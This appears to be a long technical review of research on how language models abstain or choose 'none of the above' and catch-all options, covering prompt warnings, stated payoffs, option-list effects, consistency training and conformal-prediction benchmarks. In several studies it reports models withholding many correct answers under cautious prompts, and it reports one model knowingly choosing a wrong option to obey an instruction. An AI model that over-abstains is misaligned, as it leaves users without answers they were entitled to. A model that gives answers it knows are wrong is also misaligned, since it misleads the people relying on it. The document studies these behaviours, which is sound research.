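Gemma 4's activations suggest that its decision to commit to an answer or abstain is largely determined before it is asked to choose. A simple classifier trained on activations from right after the model answered predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94. A similar classifier for whether the answer was correct reached only 0.66. So if a model abstains on the answers it rates as uncertain, that agreement is weak evidence that either the ratings or the abstentions track correctness.

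### Taking out the warning

Kumaran also ran the decision with two prompts. The standard one repeated the warning that some questions have no correct answer, along with the advice to be safe. The neutral one simply asked the model to commit or abstain. These are the results for SimpleQA:

| Model | Abstained, standard prompt | Abstained, neutral prompt | Neutral prompt, right answers | Neutral prompt, wrong answers |
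|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.2% | 34.6% | 28.3% | 45.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.1% | 46.4% | 39.9% | 54.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 15.3% | 3.3% | 2.1% | 5.0% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 9.0% | 10.4% | 7.7% | 15.3% |

Without the warning, GPT-4o abstained less than half as often, but Qwen's abstention rate did not fall. All four models were still more likely to abstain when their answers were wrong.

An abstention by GPT-4o was a slightly better sign of a wrong answer under the neutral prompt. About 48% of the answers it withheld were wrong, compared with 43% under the standard prompt and 36% of all its answers. About 62% of the extra answers it withheld under the standard prompt were right, close to its overall accuracy of 64%. The warning did make the answers it committed to more reliable, with 80% right compared with 70% without the warning. Whether that improvement justifies withholding so many right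 answers depends on how harmful an error would be, which neither prompt specified.

Abstention rates are also a poor guide to how much different models know. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, GPT-oss-120B got 7% of its answers right and withheld 46% of its answers under the cautious prompt. Qwen 3 235B, which reasoned before answering, got 9% right and withheld 25%. GPT-4o withheld a far larger share on SimpleQA, even though most of its answers there were right.

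### Do models respond to stated payoffs?

If models abstained to avoid errors that would lower their score, they would do so more often when the scoring made a wrong answer worse relative to abstaining. Moon tested this with the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed. In Moon's version, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0 and abstaining earns $t$ points, so answering has the higher expected score only if the chance of being right is above $t$. The prompt stated both the threshold and the reward.

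The main test covered four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3), each at three stages of training. They answered short factual questions without a list of options. With the rule alone and $t$ at 0.75, they abstained on an average of 20% of questions. When Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", the average rose to 91%.

The threshold had almost no effect. Raising $t$ from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 points with the extra line and by 5.5 points without it, although a higher threshold should never make a model answer more. In the worst case, a model made inconsistent decisions on 40% of the questions, such as declining at a low threshold and then answering at a higher one. An abstention rate of 91% leaves little room for an increase, but the models could have answered more often at 0.5, since they got 35% to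 61% of the questions right when the prompt told them never to abstain.

The models may have failed to follow the rule because they didn't know how likely they were to be right. Moon tested this by giving them the probability. Each prompt included the model's own answer and a stated chance that it was correct, such as 70%, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. At 70%, the model should answer when $t$ is 0.5 and abstain when $t$ is 0.9. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the average score was 0.037. Even a model that followed the rule only gradually could have scored 0.22. Not knowing their chances of being right therefore doesn't fully explain the models' failure.

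The models' decisions to answer or abstain were also weakly related to their stated confidence. They answered only 6 percentage points more often when their stated confidence was above the threshold than when it was below, and whether this difference was statistically detectable depended on the grading method. At $t = 0.75$, all 12 models scored worse than a model that always abstains.

Larger models seem more responsive. Kalai and colleagues found that four frontier models abstained more as $t$ rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 all four still scored worse than they would have by always abstaining. Moon also reviews several studies with other payoffs. Wu and colleagues (2025) stated rewards and penalties for multiple-choice questions and found that frontier models declined to answer more often as the penalty grew, but not in the way that would maximize their score. The models did better when the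 prompt separated answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected payoff.

RiskEval (Wang et al., 2026) compared models' decisions to answer or abstain with their verbal confidence, and found that abstention barely changed as the penalty for wrong answers varied. Applying a threshold to the stated confidence afterwards gave better scores than the models' own decisions, so the confidence contained useful information that the models had not used. Kim and Jung (2026) similarly found that telling a model to abstain had more effect than the size of the penalty.

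I-CALM, by Zong and colleagues (2026), tested prompts that penalize errors and reward abstaining. Models were far more sensitive to the reward than to the penalty. Some of that difference is rational. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses $c$ points and abstaining earns $r$, the confidence threshold for answering is $(c+r)/(1+c)$. Starting from a penalty of 1 and no reward, adding 0.1 to the reward raises the threshold from 0.50 to 0.55, but adding 0.1 to the penalty raises it only to 0.52. The result seems to conflict with Moon's, since $t$ is also a reward for abstaining and had almost no effect. Moon suggests that models respond much more to whether abstaining earns anything than to how much it earns.

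### Probability without a decision

A decision model's probability for an abstain or catch-all option can be informative even when the model doesn't choose it. In one test, Jev judged 25 dialogues against a rubric that allowed the rating "not applicable". Its probability for that rating rose with the number of times people gave it (rank correlation 0.62). Because the test was so small, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8.

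A rank correlation also doesn't measure whether the probabilities are too high or too low. If different wording halved all of them, the correlation would still be 0.62, but a program that marks a dialogue "not applicable" when the probability exceeds 0.50 would never do so.

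## Why do added options shift the probabilities?

Added options shift the probabilities mainly because most models process the whole list before scoring any option. Even an irrelevant option that receives almost no probability can change the odds between the others. Three other causes may contribute: models compare options instead of judging each one separately, some wordings are more probable than others regardless of the question, and training teaches models to give only the replies a prompt permits. Researchers have not yet measured how much each cause matters.

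### Picking the least wrong answer

A model can do well on a multiple-choice test by ranking the right answer above the others, without identifying the others as false. Such a model would often miss "none of the above", which has no content of its own to compare with the question. Wang, Zhao and colleagues proposed this explanation in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024), after testing seven models. For each model, they kept only the MMLU and MedMCQA questions it answered correctly in every order of the options, so a preference for certain letters could not explain the results.

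When asked about each option separately, as a yes/no question, GPT-4o accepted 95% of the right answers on MMLU but also 27% of the wrong ones. Llama 3 70B accepted 97% of the right answers and 58% of the wrong ones. Both models had reliably picked the right answer from lists that included wrong answers they would also have accepted.

In another test, Wang and colleagues replaced the right answer with "none of the above". The third column below shows how often a model would reject all three wrong answers if its errors were independent, calculated by cubing the second column.

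| Model, on MMLU | Rejects one wrong answer | Would reject all three | Chooses "none of the above" when it is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.0% | 38.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 65.9% | 28.6% | 43.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 68.5% | 32.1% | 23.7% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 58.8% | 20.3% | 24.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 41.7% | 7.3% | 22.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.7% | 8.3% | 18.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 52.5% | 14.5% | 17.2% |

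Six of the seven models chose the catch-all more often than predicted in the third column. Their failure to reject wrong answers is therefore enough to explain why they missed it, without any special bias against the option. This check is rough because a model that wrongly accepts one answer to a question may be more likely to accept the others too. The predictions in the third column would then be too low, and the comparison could miss some bias.

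The yes/no results may also partly reflect a bias toward answering "yes". Llama 3 70B accepted right answers far more often than wrong ones, so it could tell them apart to some extent, but it accepted answers too readily. Saying "yes" to several options therefore may not mean that the model treated them all as correct.

Wang and colleagues found that the token probability of "yes" for the most convincing wrong answer was, on average, 84% to 99% as high as for the right answer. However, the average for wrong answers included only those the model had accepted. For Llama 3 8B, the probabilities were 16.4% for right answers and 16.3% for wrong ones. Since "yes" was more likely than "no" in all of these cases, at least two-thirds of the model's probability must have been on words other than "yes" and "no".

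Two further tests used questions the models had originally got wrong. In the first, Wang and colleagues let the models select every answer they considered correct, and they included the right one 79% to 94% of the time. This result is hard to interpret without knowing how many answers they selected, because selecting all of them would score 100%. In the second, the researchers replaced the wrong answer each model had picked with a meaningless token. The models then chose the right answer 31% to 58% of the time, while guessing among the three remaining answers would give 33%. Some models had apparently ranked the right answer a close second, but others may have been guessing.

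If models pick the least wrong answer, they should choose a catch-all more often when the other options fit the question badly. Munot's results are consistent with this, since decision models nearly always chose the catch-all over random software tools but rarely chose it over plausible articles of the human rights convention. The explanation fits the logic questions of Ling and colleagues less well, because models chose "Unknown" too often. They should have rarely chosen an option without content there too, unless the question gave it content by mentioning "undetermined" as a possible answer.

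### Reading the whole list

Luce's axiom would hold if every option had a fixed score, but in most models a new option can change the scores of all the others.

*Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) describes an example from work at Google in 2022 that compared the company's models with the World Values Survey, a questionnaire about people's values in many countries. Asked how important family is, a model might give "very important" a probability of 84% and "not very important" 7%. Removing the option "not at all important", which had received very little probability, might change these figures to 75% and 15%, and the ratio between them would fall from 12 to 5.

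Part of this change could be sensible, because "not very important" is the lowest rating on the shorter scale and should take over the probability of the rating below it on the longer scale. That doesn't explain why "very important" would lose 9 points. Johnson offers these figures as an illustration, not an average over many questions, and Google has since retired the models.

Rajput and colleagues measured the effect in Jev with almost 300,000 calls. Each test started with a short text, such as a message from a bank customer, and two labels for it, the right one and its strongest rival. The researchers then added a third label and measured how much the log odds between the first two changed. A shift of 0.3 in log odds moves a probability of 0.70 to 0.63 or 0.76, depending on its direction.

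| Added label | Typical shift in log odds |
|---|---|
| Unrelated news topic | 0.20–0.23 |
| Random label from the same dataset | 0.20–0.21 |
| Label similar to the right one | 0.26–0.31 |
| Label similar to the rival | 0.24–0.32 |
| Paraphrase of the rival | 0.43–0.52 |

These are root-mean-square shifts after subtracting random variation between identical calls, which was 0.15 to 0.17. The ranges cover two datasets, BANKING77 and CLINC150, and include only the roughly a quarter of texts for which both original labels were plausible.

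The unrelated news topic received at most 0.1% of the probability, yet it changed the odds between the other two labels. The shift remained when Rajput and colleagues gave the options neutral names such as "Option 37" and put the label text in the description. It grew with the length of the list, reaching about 1.0 in log-odds with 255 options, most of them unrelated to the text. A shift of that size is enough to move a probability of 0.70 to 0.46 or 0.86. Accuracy over all texts fell from 85.3% to 81.4%.

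The best evidence that reading the list causes the shift comes from comparing two other models. Kev-4B scores each option without seeing the others, and its odds shifted by only 0.01 to 0.03. Qwen3.5-4B-Base read the whole list in its prompt, and its odds shifted by 0.70 to 1.10. The models also differ in their training, which could explain some of the difference. Extra text alone doesn't seem to cause the shift. When Jev received up to 128 unrelated yes/no questions in the same call, the average probability of the right label changed by less than 0.001.

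Some of the larger shifts were reasonable. Adding a paraphrase of the rival reduced the right label's average probability only from 0.656 to 0.640, whereas Luce's axiom would have reduced it to about 0.49. The paraphrase's probability came almost entirely from the rival's original wording, as it should. The paraphrase received about a third of their combined probability, which isn't clearly wrong, since nothing determines how two wordings of the same answer should split it.

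Rajput and colleagues added only specific labels. The meaning of a catch-all option depends on the rest of the list, so adding one might cause larger or smaller shifts.

### When a merged option gets too little

A catch-all that replaces the right answer has to combine the probabilities of several possibilities. Noh and colleagues studied a simpler version of this task with d3, a family of decision models that answer questions about images. In one example, the smallest model had to say where a guitar was in relation to a dog, and it gave "upper left" a probability of 0.98. When the researchers merged this option with "bottom right", the model gave the merged option only 0.31 and picked "center" instead.

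An option that merges two others, such as "upper left or bottom right", can't be less likely than "upper left" alone. But the smallest model gave 31% of 3,427 merged options a probability at least 5 points lower than that of their most likely part. On average, merged options received 11.5 points less than the sum of their parts. The shortfall was 5.4 points for the largest model, which has 26 billion parameters.

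When options were merged into one, the average of their separate probabilities predicted the merged option's probability better than their sum did. This may be because the model scores how well an option's text fits the image. A merged option that is half wrong fits worse than the correct option alone, even though the merged option is more likely to be true.

Noh and colleagues also added and removed options, then compared the renormalized probabilities of the options that appeared in both lists, using the same measure as Teng and colleagues. The shifts are in percentage points.

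| Change to the list | Smallest model (0.85 billion parameters) | Larger model (8.4 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering the options | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| Adding an option from another question | 5.5 | 6.7 |
| Removing an option | 6.4 | 12.2 |

When an option is added or removed, most of the shift comes from the change in the list's contents and not from the change in order. In the first comparison, the lists with an added or missing option were also in a new random order, so their figures included some effect of order. For the smallest model, adding an option seemed to matter no more than shuffling the list. To remove the effect of order, the researchers sorted the options alphabetically every time. Adding an option still shifted the smallest model's probabilities by 4.1 points, and removing one shifted them by 5.5. For the larger model, the shifts were 4.7 and 11.7 points.

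This may not be true of ordinary language models that answer by letter. In three Qwen3-VL models, reordering the options caused shifts of 23 to 25 points, while adding or removing an option caused shifts of 20 to 22. Sensitivity to order could explain most of the effect of adding or removing an option.

### Training a model to be consistent

Noh and colleagues then developed a training method called CORE, for "coherence under regrouping". It presents each training question several times with different lists. Some lists reorder the options, some merge them, some leave one out, and some add an option from another question. All the versions share one target distribution:

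$$q = 0.7\,P_0 + 0.3\,h$$

$P_0$ is the model's answer before training, averaged over two orders, and $h$ puts nearly all its probability on the right answer. If the original probabilities are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 and the first option is right, the targets are about 0.71, 0.22 and 0.07. When a version merges the last two options, the merged option's target is their sum, 0.29. When a version leaves an option out, the method rescales the remaining targets. An option borrowed from another question has a target close to zero.

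During training, the model samples answers from its current distribution $p$ and earns a reward for each sampled answer $a$:

$$r(a) = \log q(a) - \log p(a)$$

The reward is positive if the model gives the answer less probability than the target does, and negative if it gives more. The average reward is highest when the model's distribution matches the target. The second term is essential because, in pilot runs without it, the model gave merged options that did not contain the right answer 3.7 to 5.2 times the total probability of their parts.

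| Smallest model | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | CORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch when options are merged | 14.8 | 19.3 | 5.8 |
| Shift from adding an option | 5.5 | 10.4 | 4.5 |
| Shift from removing an option | 6.4 | 12.3 | 5.2 |
| Shift from reordering | 5.5 | 9.5 | 4.1 |
| ECE | 5.6 | 21.3 | 1.7 |
| Accuracy | 60.8% | 66.6% | 67.1% |

All the figures except accuracy are in percentage points. Ordinary fine-tuning, which rewarded only the right answer, made the model more accurate but less consistent. It raised the model's confidence on each version of a question separately, and nothing in the training kept the model consistent across versions.

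CORE raised accuracy by about as much and cut the mismatch from merging by more than half. The smallest model's shifts from adding and removing options fell only a little, but the larger model's shift from removing an option fell from 12.2 to 5.0. The smallest model's average confidence on the original lists stayed at about 64%, so it did not improve by becoming less confident overall. The researchers chose the training settings using the same questions they reported results on, which may make the method look slightly better than it is.

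These results suggest that much of the inconsistency comes from how a model was trained and isn't an inevitable result of reading the whole list. They don't show that CORE would fix the probability of "none of the above", which covers several answers without naming them. Every merged option in the study named its parts, and the method worked less well when the wording changed from "X or Y" to "X / Y". Noh and colleagues leave options that don't name the answers they cover, such as "left half", for future work.

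### Broad categories

Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, tested text options that cover several answers without naming them. Jev and the open model Laya sorted 2,500 short texts twice, once directly into specific labels and once into broad categories. A category's probability should equal the sum of its labels' probabilities. The two sets of probabilities differed by an average of 22 to 35 points for Jev and 42 to 69 for Laya, depending on the dataset, on a scale where 100 points means no overlap.

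In one example, a user wanted help paying an electricity bill. Jev gave the specific label "pay bill" a probability of 1.00. The dataset files this label under banking, but when the options were broad categories, Jev gave "utility" the highest probability and banking zero. A person who couldn't see what each category contained might well do the same. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from unclear category names rather than faulty arithmetic.

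The disagreement also doesn't show which set of probabilities is better. Choosing a label through the broad categories lowered Jev's accuracy on CLINC150 from 91.0% to 68.1%, but raised Laya's from 23.1% to 44.4%. Joy changed the instructions, the length of the list and the order of the options together, so the study can't separate their effects.

One cause is Laya's temperature setting, which depends on the number of options. It is about 1.0 for six to ten options and 0.5 for eleven or more. Adding an eleventh option therefore roughly doubles the difference between any two logits after scaling. Odds of 3 to 1 become about 9 to 1, even if the new option doesn't change the logits before scaling.

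### Wording, position and rarity

Some options get more probability because of their wording, regardless of the question. Johnson found that Google's models favoured "very important" on many survey questions, and sometimes gave almost no probability to answers containing "rather". To correct for this, Johnson estimated how likely each answer was after a neutral prompt and adjusted the survey probabilities accordingly. The adjustment roughly halved PaLM's probability for "very important" on a question about religion.

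"None of the above" could be at a similar disadvantage, which would help explain why Tam and colleagues got different results with "answer not found".

A separate problem is that different wordings of the same answer split its probability. When a model answers in its own words, a wrong answer with only one common name can get a higher probability than a right answer with several. Holtzman and colleagues proposed in 2021 that this makes models look worse than they are. A catch-all answer seems especially vulnerable, since it can be worded in many ways, such as "none of these" or "not listed".

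Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out a limit on this effect. Competition can't change the model's choice if the probability outside the listed answers is smaller than the gap between the top two:

$$1 - \sum_i P(i) < P(\text{first}) - P(\text{second})$$

Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55, "puddle" has 0.35, and other strings share the remaining 0.10. Even if all of those other strings meant "puddle", the total probability for that meaning would be only 0.45.

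In tests of six models, including GPT-3 and FLAN-T5, nearly all the probability went to the letters when the prompt showed lettered options and one solved example. With the options and two solved examples, competition could affect at most 5% of the instruction-tuned models' answers. Competition therefore can't explain why models avoid "none of the above" on a lettered list, though it may matter in tests that score the full text of each answer without showing the options.

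Wiegreffe and colleagues also tested a correction that divides an answer's probability given the question by its probability without the question. It helped when the prompt did not show the options, but generally lowered accuracy for the models that did best with the options visible. For a catch-all, the correction could also remove useful information, because "none of the above" should start with a low probability if it is rarely the right answer.

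Position seems to matter less than wording. In Rajput and colleagues' tests, a label similar to the rival shifted the odds toward the right answer by 0.18 when it came first and 0.10 when it came last. For unrelated labels, the average shift was close to zero in every position. Ling and colleagues found that moving "Unknown" changed the abstention rate by only a few points.

If models avoid "none of the above" because it is seldom right on real exams, showing them solved examples where it is right should make them choose it more often. Wang and colleagues tried this and got mixed results. On MMLU, the rate at which models correctly chose "none of the above" rose from 24% to 49% for GPT-3.5 and from 60% to 69% for GPT-4o. It hardly changed for Llama 3 8B, and fell from 17% to 7% for Llama 2 13B. The increases are also hard to interpret, because the models could have copied the answer from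 the examples. Even with the examples, GPT-4o missed almost a third of the questions, all of which it had answered correctly in their original form.

### Training to choose something

Post-training teaches a base model, which has learned only to predict text, to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. It may also teach the model to choose an option when every option is wrong. *Wait, that's not an option* (Góral, Wiśnios et al., 2024) tested this with questions that offered two wrong answers and no option such as "none of the above". In one example, the prompt asked for 0 + 0, offered only 1 and 4, and told the model to reply solely with A or B. A model passed if it pointed out that neither option was right or gave the correct answer anyway.

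| Model | Base | Instruction tuning only | With preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 99% | – | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41% | – | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 80% | – | 39% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 92% | 12% | 100% |

These pass rates are for arithmetic questions without a warning that the answer might be missing. Post-training sharply lowered the rate in the three Qwen models, but the version of DeepSeekMath with preference training never chose a wrong option, so preference training doesn't always have this effect.

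The test also measures obedience, because a model that follows the instruction fails, while a base model that ignores it and continues the text with "0" passes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed only 0.1% of the time with the standard prompt, but 99% of the time when the prompt warned that the answer might not be listed. It could evidently detect that the correct answer was missing, but followed the instruction anyway when it had no warning. GPT-4o passed less than 1% of the time even with the warning, although it got every question right when the correct answer was one of the two options.

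Other experiments suggest the opposite. In Ling and colleagues' study, instruction tuning made the two smallest Gemma 4 models choose "Unknown" more often. Adding that option also raised its relative probability more in an instruction-tuned Olmo model than in the base model. The small models in Moon's study abstained far more often when the prompt listed "I abstain" as a permitted reply.

These findings are compatible if post-training mainly teaches models to use the replies the prompt permits. A model allowed to reply only with A or B would then pick one of them, and a model allowed to reply "Unknown" would use that option freely. This would not explain every result, since instruction tuning had little effect on how often the two largest Gemma models abstained. A direct test would give a base model and its post-trained version the same unanswerable questions, with and without a catch-all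 option.

Góral and colleagues suggest that the habit may come from the people who rate answers for preference training. They checked 50 examples from one public dataset of such ratings and found that more than 40% of the preferred answers were wrong. The sample was small, and they did not test whether training on corrected ratings would change a model's behavior.

They also gave 50 people a quiz with 27 ordinary questions and three with no right option. On average, people spotted 2.02 of the three, and 14 spotted none. The paper says that over 80% of participants struggled with these questions, but its own figures rule this out. The other 36 must have spotted 101 out of 108, so at least 29 of the 50 spotted all three.

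### People and "all other causes"

Psychologists have found a similar weakness in people. In 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree, a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start, with a last branch for all other problems. When the researchers left out several specific causes, people should have added the probability of those causes to the last branch, but both laypeople and professional mechanics added far too little.

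Support theory, which Tversky and Koehler published in 1994, offers an explanation. It says that people judge a description of an event and not the event itself, according to how much evidence the description brings to mind. If $s$ is this support, the judged probability of $A$ as opposed to $B$ is

$$P(A, B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}.$$

Suppose $A$ covers two separate possibilities, $A_1$ and $A_2$. The theory then says that

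$$s(A) \le s(A_1 \text{ or } A_2) = s(A_1) + s(A_2).$$

People may judge "death from natural causes" less likely than "death from heart disease, cancer or another natural cause", because the longer description reminds them of specific causes. "None of the above" lists no possibilities, so it should get especially little support.

Noh and colleagues compare their results for merged options with this research, but the parallel is imperfect. In the original theory, people underrate an event because its description leaves out the parts, and naming the parts raises the estimate to the sum of their probabilities. The merged options in the d3 tests named their parts, yet the models still gave them too little probability. A 1997 revision by Rottenstreich and Tversky allows for some shortfall even when the parts are named, so people and models may differ less than the original theory implies.

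Forgetting also explains less about models than about people. Removing a branch from the fault tree may stop people from thinking of that cause. But a model that can work out an answer can do so without the list, as the smaller drop in mathematics in the study by Tam and colleagues suggests. Models are more like people using the fault tree in subjects where they mostly compare the listed answers.

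People and some models also err in opposite directions. People gave "all other problems" too little probability, whereas some models choose a catch-all too often, as Qwen3-8B did on Demir's legal questions before fine-tuning. A failure to think of unlisted possibilities can't explain these models' error, because it would make them choose "none" too rarely.

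## Do benchmarks that use these options mismeasure uncertainty?

Some benchmarks that use these options do mismeasure uncertainty. One from 2024 added "I don't know" and "none of the above" to every question, although neither was ever correct, and measured uncertainty by how many options a model could not rule out. When the two options were removed, measured uncertainty fell for 12 of 17 models, and several comparisons behind the benchmark's main conclusions reversed. Benchmarks where "none of the above" is sometimes correct are more useful, because they reveal errors that don't show up on ordinary questions. But their scores don't separate a model's ability to recognize that the right answer is missing from how readily it chooses that option.

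### Measuring uncertainty by counting options

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification*, argued that leaderboards should report models' uncertainty as well as their accuracy. They tested open models on 10,000 questions in each of five tasks: exam questions, reading comprehension, commonsense inference, dialogue replies and news summaries. Every question had four substantive options (A to D), followed by "I don't know" (E) and "None of the above" (F). The right answer was always one of the first four.

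Their measure comes from conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of options instead of a single answer. The researcher chooses how often the set must contain the right answer. A model that knows the subject can meet that target with one option per set, while a model that is guessing needs to include almost every option, so the average set size serves as a measure of uncertainty.

The method starts with calibration questions, whose answers the researcher knows. Suppose there are nine, and the model gives the right answers probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. Each question gets a score of one minus that probability, so the scores run from 0.05 to 0.90. The threshold is the score in position

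$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

when the scores are in ascending order. Here $n$ is the number of calibration questions, $\alpha$ is the error rate the researcher will accept, and the brackets mean rounding up. With nine questions and an error rate of 20%, the position is 8 and the threshold is 0.70. For each new question, the set then includes every option with a score of at most 0.70, which means a probability of at least 0.30.

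| Option | Easy question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|
| A (right) | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| I don't know | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| None of the above | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| **Set** | A | A, "I don't know" |

If new questions come from the same source as the calibration questions, the sets contain the right answer at least 80% of the time, averaged over many questions. This is because the score of a new question's right answer is equally likely to take any position among the ten scores. The set includes the right answer if its score is in one of the first eight positions, which has a probability of 8/10.

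This argument concerns only the score of the right answer, so a benchmark could add any number of impossible options without breaking the guarantee. The sets could become larger, though. An impossible option adds to a set's size whenever its probability is high enough, as "I don't know" does for the hard question. It can also take probability from the right answers to the calibration questions. If the 0.30 in the example fell to 0.20, the cutoff would also fall to 0.20, and more options would get into the sets of other questions.

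The method also works without token probabilities. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a study of medical questions, samples answers to each question repeatedly and uses their frequencies instead. If 17 of 20 samples pick the right answer, the question's score is 0.15.

Ye and colleagues used half of each dataset for calibration and accepted an error rate of 10%. They averaged the results of three prompts and two scoring formulas, LAC and APS. LAC is the formula used in the example. APS scores an option by adding its probability to those of all the more likely options, so for the easy question, A scores 0.80 and B scores 0.90.

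The sets contained the right answer about as often as intended. In the main comparison of 11 models, every model's average across the five tasks was above 90%, and the lowest figure for any single task was 89.56%. Set size was also related to accuracy. InternLM-7B's accuracy on exam questions, for example, was 87% when the set contained one option and 13% when it contained all six. An earlier study, *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering* (2023), also found that accuracy fell as sets grew, in every subject it tested.

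### What the two impossible options changed

The models almost never chose the extra options. Averaged over 17 models and all five tasks, they picked "I don't know" on 0.6% of questions and "none of the above" on 0.2%. The highest rate on any task was 5.9%, for Yi-6B choosing "I don't know" on exam questions. Avoiding both options made sense given the prompts, because the solved examples, like the test questions, had their right answers among A to D.

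However, an option can enter a set without being the model's top choice. Ye and colleagues give the example of Yi-34B, which was asked what causes muscle fatigue during repeated sprints. With APS, its set was {A, B, D} under one prompt, {A, "none of the above"} under another and {A, "I don't know"} under the third. The last two sets each count as two options, even though only A names a cause.

When Ye and colleagues excluded the two options, average set size fell from 1.93 to 1.61 for Yi-34B, from 2.06 to 1.69 for Qwen-72B and from 2.36 to 1.89 for Yi-6B. They describe the sizes as relatively consistent, but a set always contains at least one option, so the drop for Yi-34B was about a third of the largest drop possible.

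Removing the extra options also affects the paper's best-known conclusion, that a more accurate model can be less certain. Ye and colleagues support it with four pairs of models, and the comparison reverses in all four. The accuracies in parentheses come from the six-option version.

| Task | More accurate model | Less accurate model | Set sizes with the extra options | Set sizes without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
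| Dialogue replies | InternLM-7B (43.7%) | MPT-7B (24.4%) | 3.63 and 3.59 | 3.13 and 3.75 |
| Exam questions | Qwen-7B (55.2%) | Llama-2-7B (45.6%) | 3.26 and 3.20 | 2.78 and 3.45 |
| Commonsense | Qwen-14B (91.0%) | Yi-6B (76.5%) | 2.02 and 1.88 | 1.54 and 1.77 |
| News summaries | InternLM-7B (34.4%) | Falcon-7B (24.7%) | 4.47 and 3.92 | 3.69 and 3.77 |

The clearest sign of the problem is InternLM-7B's average set size of 4.47 options on news summaries. Each question had only four possible answers, so the sets must have included, on average, at least 0.47 options that could never be right.

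Removing the extra options also weakens a second conclusion, that larger models can be less certain than smaller ones. The paper lists five cases in which a larger model had bigger sets than a smaller one from the same family. Without those options, the larger model has bigger sets in only one of the five, Qwen-72B against Qwen-14B on reading comprehension (1.52 against 1.41).

Accuracy and set size measure different things, although the two extra options exaggerated how often they conflict. On news summaries, Mistral-7B was more accurate than Qwen-14B (62% against 49%), but it had larger sets even without those options (2.28 against 2.04).

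For five of the weaker models, excluding the two extra options made the sets larger, probably as a side effect of APS. On a four-option list, the least likely option always has an APS score of 1, because the probabilities add up to 1. If the right answer is the least likely option on more than a tenth of the calibration questions, the threshold is also 1, and every set includes all four options. A model that guessed at random would have APS sets of 4.0 options. Its LAC sets would average about 3.6, since they must include 90% of the options to contain the right answer 90% of the time. The average of the two is 3.8, close to Falcon-7B's 3.76. When the two extra options are included and rank at the bottom, the real options score below 1, so the threshold can exclude some of them.

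Ye and colleagues argue that the extra options make the tasks harder and the measure more precise. Without them, Llama-2-70B, DeepSeek-67B and Yi-6B all have an average set size of 1.89, while with them Yi-6B stands out at 2.36. Yi-6B also chose "I don't know" more often than any other model, so the difference may reflect real doubt. But set size counts "I don't know" as another candidate answer, even though it isn't one. A simple correction would be to delete both options from each set before counting. This could not reduce coverage, because neither is ever the correct answer, although it would not undo their effect on the threshold.

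### Lists of different length

An average set size of 3.6 means complete ignorance on a four-option list, but on a ten-option list it means the model has ruled out most of the answers. Averaging set sizes over datasets with different list lengths therefore gives the longest lists the most weight.

Azad, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Saying "Maybe"*, extended the work of Ye and colleagues to 18 models that answer questions about images. On MMMU-Pro, whose questions have up to ten options, Gemma 3 27B had an average set size of 8.2, not far below the 9 that guessing would require with ten options. On ScienceQA, a school science test with fewer options per question, its average was 2.0. The paper's overall figure for this model, 4.1, is an average over six datasets and doesn't represent either result. Comparing models on the same datasets is safer. In those comparisons, the larger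 models in each family had smaller sets on average, which contradicts Ye and colleagues' second conclusion.

Ye and colleagues gave every question six options, but lists of the same length can still differ in difficulty. The dialogue and summary questions originally had two options, and the researchers borrowed two more from unrelated questions. A model that rules out the borrowed options as irrelevant has only two plausible answers left. A set of two answers then means that the model has eliminated neither of them, while on an exam question it means that the model has eliminated half of the real options.

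Top probabilities have the same problem. With two options, the top choice must have a probability of at least 0.50, so 0.40 is impossible, but with ten options, 0.40 is four times chance.

### One option for several kinds of ignorance

A model may have no answer to choose because it doesn't know the answer, because the options omit it, or because the question has no answer. A benchmark with a single extra option can't distinguish these cases, and its results depend on which extra option it uses.

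*SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) compared "none of the above" and "I don't know" directly. Each of its 1,604 questions has two or more right answers. In the paper's method, the model picks one option at a time, and the program removes each pick from the list. After the first pick, the list also includes an extra option that stops the program if the model picks it. The program also stops when the model gives its pick a probability above 90%.

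| Model | Extra option | Found exactly the right answers | Share of selected answers that were right | Share of right answers selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 7B | None of the above | 29.3% | 83.3% | 70.2% |
| Phi-3 7B | I don't know | 28.2% | 80.9% | 73.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | None of the above | 19.9% | 78.7% | 56.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | I don't know | 17.6% | 75.5% | 58.0% |
| Bloomz 7B | None of the above | 20.2% | 66.6% | 54.9% |
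| Bloomz 7B | I don't know | 18.0% | 65.6% | 55.8% |

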